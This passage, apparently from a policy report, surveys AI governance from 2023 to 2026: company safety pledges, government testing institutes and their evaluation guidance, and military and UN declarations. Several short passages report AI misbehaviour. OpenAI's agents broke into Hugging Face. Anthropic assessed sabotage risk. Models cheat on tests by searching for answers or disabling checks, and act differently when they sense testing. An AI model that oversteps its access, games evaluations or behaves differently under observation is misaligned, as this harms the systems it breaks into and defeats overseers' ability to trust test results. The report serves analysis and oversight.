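DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese competitors of the American signatories, never signed the Seoul commitments. The three Chinese companies that signed did not publish what they had promised. This gave American companies an argument for making their own restraint conditional.

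### Promises to pause become conditional

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems. By this reasoning, a company that pauses alone loses ground to others that continue, perhaps with fewer precautions, so the world may end up no safer. METR's policy director saw the change as further evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that replacing clear thresholds with looser judgements would let danger rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

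By July the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern, so it is not a neutral judge. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. Anthropic says that its commitment to scaling safely has not changed and that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that would require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

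These replies do not refute the main point. The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose competitors carry on, and every signatory knew in May 2024 that it had competitors. Anthropic removed a pledge without claiming that the original danger had gone away. The argument about collective action is still serious, and it may be right.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed a coordinated slowdown in some form. In the institute's reading, the slowdown would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company can meet those conditions alone, and they would require an agreement between two governments that are competing over chips.

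### OpenAI's pause and slower releases

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks. The pause came after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI also adopted a rule requiring automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

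Some of the work stayed paused for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of workloads would resume only after OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. This delay is evidence of restraint, since idle training time is expensive for a company short of compute.

The pause is weaker evidence that the Seoul mechanism works. A security incident prompted it, and OpenAI was still rewriting its framework at the time. According to Axios, most of that framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The new rule may turn out to be more useful than the old thresholds because it has a time limit and requires staff to stop by default if they are unsure.

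There is less evidence about the promise not to deploy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not always behave as their developers intended. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models first to selected partners and slowing some releases, but that neither company was stopping. A slower release can cost a company sales, but the final step in the Seoul text is not to release a model at all if the company cannot keep the risks below the threshold.

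### What outside evaluators get to see

Under the Seoul text, when companies cannot publish details, they should share them with trusted outsiders "as appropriate". Some American developers have shown confidential material to independent evaluators.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has the longest public record. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act against human intentions in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it.

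For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version and other internal materials. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February 2026 and then a revision it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. The review also described what Anthropic had removed from the public version, which gave readers some idea of what was missing.

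In a broader, 186-page risk report in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of very low.

Access like METR's matters because a public report may give readers too favourable a view, which an OECD questionnaire would not correct. But METR had that access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and it could not compel Anthropic to change anything.

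The practice has spread to a few other companies. In early 2026 four American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, and METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where the report noted otherwise.

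### The New Delhi pledges

Companies made another set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the AI summit in New Delhi. The Indian government announced them on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

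*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two commitments. Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They will also improve how they test their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

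Both are useful, and the second is somewhat relevant to safety, since a model tested mainly in English may behave worse in other languages. Neither requires a company to set a threshold or hold back a model. The seven international companies had all agreed to do both when they signed the Seoul commitments.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was glad there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less impressed, telling Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors.

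## The network of government AI testing institutes

To check a company's claims about its AI model, a government needs staff who can test the model. The United States and the United Kingdom launched AI safety institutes to do this testing at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network to link the institutes.

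The governments left most of the network's details for later. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the founding statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and mentioned only what cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and developing tests together. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members, and Kenya took the last place in the network.

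### Ten members and $11 million

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it.

In a joint mission statement, the members said they wanted a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and of ways to reduce them. They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and including more countries. The launch fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses the US institute, also summarises a joint statement on risk assessment. Under that statement, assessments of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive,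 multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, none of which requires a government to decide how much risk is too much.

The most concrete announcement was funding of more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video). The concerns included fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse material.

| Who pledged | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
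| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for the fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including some research on synthetic content |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting synthetic content and preventing harm from it |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Academic research |
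| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million | Safeguards in the design and use of models |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | The joint research agenda |

These pledges total $11.3 million counting one year of South Korea's funding, or $16.7 million counting all four years. The American pledge was the largest for the first year, but only part of it was for synthetic content. The US share depended on USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025, less than a year after the announcement.

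### How small choices change a score

If institutes test models in different ways, a government can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the testing methods. The Network studied this problem in its first joint exercise. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with openly published weights. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes something up when it should rely on a given text.

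The main lesson was that small differences in procedure, and in how testers tuned the model to perform well, could affect the results. NIST did not quantify the effect in its launch fact sheet. The exercise was a pilot for a broader one that covered ten languages and took place before the Paris summit in February 2025. A later round dealt with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves.

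NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that the Network later published under its new initials, explains several ways such differences arise, including the number of attempts a model is allowed. A model that solves each problem in a set one time in five scores about 20% with a single attempt at each. If testers allow ten independent attempts and count a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

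Other choices are harder to spot. Companies that host the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can read at once, which can make it less capable. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another. If a company's safeguards are switched on, the model may refuse a dangerous task that it could have completed, and a careless tester would record the refusal as inability. Even with the randomness setting at zero, answers can vary because of how the host batches requests.

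An unexplained difference of this kind matters a great deal to a government deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It also matters to companies, which would have to satisfy ten national tests without a shared method. CSIS argued in 2024 that sharing one would lower trade barriers and give Washington a say in practices that mostly affect American companies. This gives the United States a reason to stay in the Network even under a president with little interest in AI safety.

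### Joint work by Britain and the United States

The American and British institutes have the closest partnership in the Network, and it predates the Network. In April 2024 their governments signed a memorandum of understanding on close collaboration between the institutes. Both governments have since changed hands, but the institutes still work together. In 2026 they published a joint paper on how to analyse the logs of AI tests, which the Network's guidance recommends to other testers.

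That summer they also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST called the results preliminary because the testers used a small set of benchmarks and could run only some of their cyber tests on the model as it was hosted. One benchmark measured whether the model could develop a working attack when given a known software flaw.

The institutes used an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to combine results from several benchmarks. In its simplest form, the method estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Researchers can use these scores to compare models that attempted different sets of tasks, provided the sets overlap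 enough.

For comparison, the institutes tested American models whose weights are not public, with the companies' outer layer of safeguards turned off. This measures the most the models can do, but the public versions have these safeguards on. In a letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quotes the institutes' finding that Kimi K3's guardrails do "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations".

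The test shows that the partnership still produces findings about dangerous abilities in AI models. It also suited both governments, because the model tested came from a Chinese competitor. The partnership would come under more strain if the British institute found something alarming in an American model and wanted to publish it.

### TRAINS and the American security agencies

At the San Francisco meeting, the United States also announced a domestic taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The US institute was to lead it, with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. They would test models for risks in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military uses.

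The arrangement made sense because no single agency has all the knowledge required. A computer scientist at NIST can build a test but may not know which step in making a weapon is hardest. People who do know often cannot discuss it outside government, let alone with nine foreign partners.

The Biden administration therefore divided American testing into two parts from the start. The Network handled methods that ten governments could discuss openly, while the taskforce handled the most dangerous subjects at home. The taskforce's aim of maintaining American leadership suited the policy that followed.

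### "Safety" disappears from the names

The US institute was left out of the Paris summit in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and gave the body largely the same responsibilities. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name.

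Lutnick said that for too long people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). He did not object to testing itself. A week earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had asked, "Is this a safe model?" and promised that the government would answer such questions without regulating.

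The new instructions kept much of the old work. CAISI was to test models and develop methods with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, much as TRAINS had. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a new international duty that fit poorly with the Network's purpose. The EU's representative in the Network is its AI Office, which oversees rules for the makers of the most advanced models, nearly all of them American. CAISI and the AI Office therefore belonged to the same technical forum but had partly opposed jobs.

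Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied Congress to establish the institute in law, reacted calmly to the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described it as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. That view was reasonable at the time, but no law established the institute, so a commerce secretary could rename it and rewrite its duties by announcement.

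Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In December, after CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British science ministry (DSIT), in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the new name and focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator.

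CAISI explained its participation in more political terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) said the aim was to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It credited CAISI with founding the Network.

Later changes in Washington followed the same pattern. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and researchers, citing the group's expanded goals of innovation and adoption, as The National (2026) reported. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact for testing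 "commercial SI systems", a phrase that read "commercial AI systems" in NIST (2025).

### What ten governments could agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus from San Diego. Evaluators should have a clear objective, make their work reproducible, check its quality and report their uncertainty. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in English may fail elsewhere.

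UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists, among the questions members left open, whether evaluations should use "risk models", or theories of how what a test measures could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, a high score on a chemistry test shows that an AI model knows chemistry but gives little evidence of whether it makes an attack more likely. Risk assessment was one of three priorities for the San Francisco meeting in 2024. Fifteen months later, the members had not agreed that a test needs any connection to a risk, partly because some useful tests measure only general ability.

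The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first best-practice document. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, testers who are neither the developer nor the customer. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

Much of the advice is sound and specific. Evaluators should decide in advance what to measure and whether a public benchmark measures it. They should check that the questions are not so easy that every leading model does well, or so widely available that models have seen the answers in training. If another model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements. They should also keep complete logs and record every setting.

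A central recommendation is to split the test questions into three sets. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore how a model behaves, then 70–80% of the total to refine prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. This prevents them from tuning the test until the model happens to do well on the questions behind that result.

The split makes results less precise for small evaluators. With 100 questions, a result might rest on about 25. If the model answers 60% of those correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, too wide to separate most competing models. The Network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. It does not say what evaluators should give up first when money is short.

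Two passages deal with problems central to AI safety. Models sometimes cheat on tests, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a check they would fail. They may also behave differently when something suggests they are being tested, and the Network warns that a model may notice the test without mentioning it. A reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety if the model knew it was being tested.

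But the exclusions are extensive. The document does not cover:

- attempts to break through a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- assessments that need specialist experts
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone compared with, say, an internet search

It also leaves out how to interpret results. These subjects make up much of what a government would need to know before calling a model safe. The gap on agents looked especially large in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

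The Network says it started with automated tests because they are probably the first that new evaluators will run, and because other guides already cover agents in more depth. Members may return to the excluded subjects later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

The Network built its guidance on AI 800-2, a draft from the US agency NIST, and cites it throughout. Other members wrote the accompanying papers: Singapore on testing complete AI systems, France on priorities for evaluators with few resources, and Canada on what evaluators should publish. The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, favours publishing as much as possible, except details that could help someone misuse a model or cheat on a test.

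### The June 2026 restriction on CAISI

In spring 2026 CAISI's position at home looked strong, but it was losing its leaders. In April the administration hired the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. In May the centre signed the agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

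On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing.

A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The reported instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological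 weapons. CAISI would keep testing models inside government.

Attackers could use a detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws to decide which model to use and for what. This is a reasonable argument for withholding particular details, but a weaker one for stopping all reports. The Canadian institute made roughly this distinction.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd valued its reports partly because they showed security flaws in Chinese models. Khanna wrote in August to ask why the administration had blocked reports and removed documents about testing agreements with companies. He also accused CAISI of refusing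 to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI.

By then the centre had lost another director, Chris Fall. A Commerce Department spokesperson cited in TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese report, said Fall resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House forced out both Fall and Burns.

### Whether the restriction still holds

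Accounts of the restriction conflict. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That is too broad. The centre's own NIST news list includes several items from after the June instruction:

- the joint British and American test of Kimi K3
- an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August
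- practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing
- a draft guide to measuring uplift, from 24 November

The centre also helped Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, develop DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions on chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale ran the tests and published the results. About 30 frontier models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

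Most likely, the pause was partial or officials relaxed it case by case. General guidance and reports on Chinese models still appear. The instruction seems to have stopped reports mainly about a new American model, and the items above include none. The Kimi K3 test includes American models only as a comparison. The instruction's exact terms remain uncertain because it is known only through unnamed officials.

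In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press described the new reporting line as informal. Critics told the news agency that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that access to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

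The centre is short of money, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and it has no permanent head. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) still invites comments on the draft guide until 22 February 2027, so the centre has enough staff and permission to produce new work on dangerous abilities.

### Survival by changing the subject

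Supporters of technical cooperation can point to a good record. All ten founding members are still in the Network more than a year and a half after Trump returned to office. They have kept meeting, and they published their first guidance in 2026. Politicians have little reason to fight over how specialists compare test settings, and the work helps American companies that want to avoid ten sets of rules.

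The Network lasted because it stopped raising awkward questions. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to seek consensus on companies' safety frameworks. The Network's guidance instead explains how evaluators can get a reliable score, without addressing what a government should do about it.

The second view is more accurate about the Network, though it exaggerates how much there was to give up. The first joint exercise tested AI models on academic knowledge, languages and hallucinations, and the United States had already assigned testing for weapons and cyberattack risks to its own taskforce. The members did give up their stated aim of reaching a common view of risk.

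The institutes themselves still test for dangerous abilities, but in smaller groups, as the Kimi K3 test and the American work on chemistry and uplift show. Little has changed for Britain, which has a large institute of its own and a direct partnership with the Americans. Kenya gets advice on how to run a benchmark, but it depends on American testers publishing their results to learn what they found in the newest American model. Since June 2026, the White House has had a say in whether they do.

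## Declarations between governments, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Most political declarations lack the staff, budgets and shared tests that allowed the testing institutes to keep cooperating. Governments negotiate a text and announce who supports it, and each then decides for itself what to do.

Under President Biden, the United States led two such texts, one on military AI and one at the United Nations (UN). Under President Trump, it has voted against UN resolutions on military AI, refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, and endorsed the New Delhi summit's statement, which required almost nothing.

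### Ten measures for military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a modest call for responsible use. The United States also proposed its own framework, while China recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

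The American framework became the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It lists ten measures that states "should" take, and these are the most practical:

- check, for example through legal reviews, that military AI will comply with international law
- have senior officials oversee systems with high-consequence uses, including weapons
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it for that purpose throughout its life
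- train users to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement
- make sure that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

The text bans no weapon and does not require a human to approve each attack. Only the state's own defence staff must be able to audit a system. Supporters promise to release "appropriate information" about how they apply the measures, but each government decides what is appropriate. A military that already tests its weapons and trains its operators could support all ten measures without changing much.

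DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were missing from the first list of supporters. Israel and Ukraine were using AI in wars at the time. The number of supporters still grew quickly. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* counted 47 in mid-November 2023, and there were 54 by the following March.

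That month the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first plenary meeting. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Supporters have also offered one another expert exchanges and training, which they promoted at a UN side event.

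It is unclear whether the working groups still meet. The UN secretary-general listed the declaration among current initiatives in June 2025, but that does not show the groups are active. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would be a better guide to American policy, since the declaration's first measure asks states to make their armed forces adopt the principles. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days.

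### Washington votes against talks on military AI

The REAIM summits continued alongside the American declaration. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". The blueprint covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons and the danger that terrorists could use AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The new document was also non-binding, but its principles were more concrete. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said this made some countries uncomfortable (The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*).

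The REAIM (2026) text makes states and individuals, rather than machines, responsible for decisions about military AI. The American declaration, which the United States had asked others to endorse two years earlier, also called for accountability within a human chain of command. The United States declined to sign the REAIM text, although the two documents were close on at least this point.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every country might be safer if all showed restraint, but each fears falling behind if it does so alone. This explains why the two leading AI powers both stayed out, but not why one of them had been willing to sign in 2023 and 2024.

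The American change of position was clearer at the UN. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. On 1 December 2025 it voted against the next version, which passed by 164 votes to 6. It also opposed a resolution on other military uses of AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The only other countries to vote against both were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

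*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) suggests that the change of administration probably contributed to the new US position on autonomous weapons, along with geopolitical tensions and objections to the wording. The other resolution's main decision was to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva. Talks do not restrict any army, so the American vote looks like opposition to a UN process that might eventually produce rules.

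### The UN resolution of March 2024

The General Assembly adopted the American-led resolution on civilian AI without a vote on 21 March 2024, with more than 120 countries as co-sponsors. Members supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and agreed to help developing countries gain access to it. They also called on governments and others not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. The resolution did not create a body to check whether anyone did these things.

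China sponsored its own resolution that year, on helping countries build AI capacity, and each power supported the other's. Kerry and colleagues see both as attempts to win influence in low- and middle-income countries, which were eager for access to AI. On that reading, broad support was easy to get because the resolutions offered help and imposed no burdens.

The UN's practical work came from another agreement, the Global Digital Compact, which its members adopted in September 2024. The compact led to a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is the main effort to continue the work of the March 2024 resolution at the UN. That resolution still stands, but the United States, which wrote it, had come to oppose the Dialogue by the time it opened in September 2025.

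### Bletchley and the refusal in Paris

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or by accident. The United States and China both signed. The governments also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again.

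South Korea, France and India hosted the three summits after Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, led an international scientific report on AI safety, modelled on the UN's climate reports and published in January 2025.

When France hosted the summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, it renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave more time to the benefits of AI, access to it, and its energy use. Bengio did not get to present his report in the official programme. The final statement had six priorities, including wider access, sustainable AI and better coordination of international governance. One of the six included safety in a list of desirable qualities.

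Sixty-two states, including China, signed, along with the African Union and the EU. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance used his speech to warn against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). According to Bruun and colleagues, observers saw the US refusal as a direct result of the administration's opposition to regulation. Britain cited concerns about national security and "global governance".

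The United States was not rejecting safety commitments when it refused to sign the Paris statement, which contained few of them. The Future of Life Institute had urged governments not to sign for that reason. The American administration probably disliked the part about coordinating international governance, and the general tone. Refusing to sign did not spare American companies any obligations, because the statement would have imposed none on them.

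### What 87 countries signed in New Delhi

A year later, the United States endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, as did China, Russia, Britain, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. The list of endorsers from the AI Impact Summit (2026) includes 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports gave 86 countries and two organisations, while Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* counts 91 countries and organisations.

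The words "safe" and "safety" don't appear in the text. A section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". It doesn't mention catastrophic harm, testing before release or the most capable models. The closest thing to a safety project is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

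The declaration's wording is equally cautious. Governments "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and several other initiatives, which does not oblige them to join or fund any of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short document. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

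The American signature is therefore weak evidence of renewed interest in international rules. The day before the summit's declaration was published, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could still endorse the declaration because nothing in it amounted to global governance.

### The American argument against global rules

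The New Delhi speech is the fullest statement of the administration's case. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that policies focused on "speculative risks" slow competition, protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He didn't explain how, but the usual reasoning is that large companies can best afford to comply with complicated rules.

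His second objection was that a central authority created in the name of safety could become a tool of "tyrannical control". He preferred rules made locally for particular uses and sectors, and cited nuclear power as a warning of what happens when countries abandon a useful technology out of fear.

Kratsios did accept that some rules are necessary. He said that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that the administration wanted Congress to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He spent much of the speech promoting American chips and models, along with US government finance for developing countries that import them.

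His point about lost benefits deserves weight, especially in countries with few doctors or teachers. But his argument about established companies is hard to reconcile with his proposal that other countries buy from American ones. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) noted that US goals largely match those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American.

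The administration also enforces its own rules abroad through chip export controls. It objects more to rules that countries make jointly than to rules that apply worldwide.

### A lower-level presence at the UN

At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States rejected the Global Dialogue, arguing that central control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments misuse AI. It did not attend the Dialogue's launch the next day.

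By July 2026 US opposition had softened slightly. When the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva, with all 193 UN members invited, the White House sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser to its science office. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, by contrast, called for a global system to govern AI, and the EU warned of a race to the bottom.

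Kratsios's warning about central control applies much better to a hypothetical world regulator than to the UN's two new institutions, which have very little power to centralise anything. The scientific panel has 40 members and a three-year term, and its leaders made no policy recommendations for fear of politicising its evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

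Written submissions before the Geneva session help explain why his message appeals to some governments. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. A country without chips or engineers may reasonably worry more about getting AI than restricting it.

### The request to the G20

The United States holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, Russia and the EU. Before the group's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new organisations to oversee AI. Stan points out that the United States was asking others not to set up bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules that it preferred.

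Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. In his video address, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, asked the ministers to set up safety tests for AI systems. The administration itself was still debating at home whether to create an American AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that polices US stockbrokers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

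The G20 ministers reached a consensus, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called a "historic moment of unity" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026)). In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they agreed to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and to limit new regulation to problems existing law cannot handle. They also called on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty".

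This was a smaller success for the United States than the headline of TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) suggests. The ministers did not rule out new oversight bodies, and their sentence on sovereignty allows for "engagement in international discussions". They also agreed to apply the principles flexibly, so the EU could sign without giving up its AI Act. In the ministers' longer statement, G20 members mentioned safety only in connection with comparing test data between trading partners.

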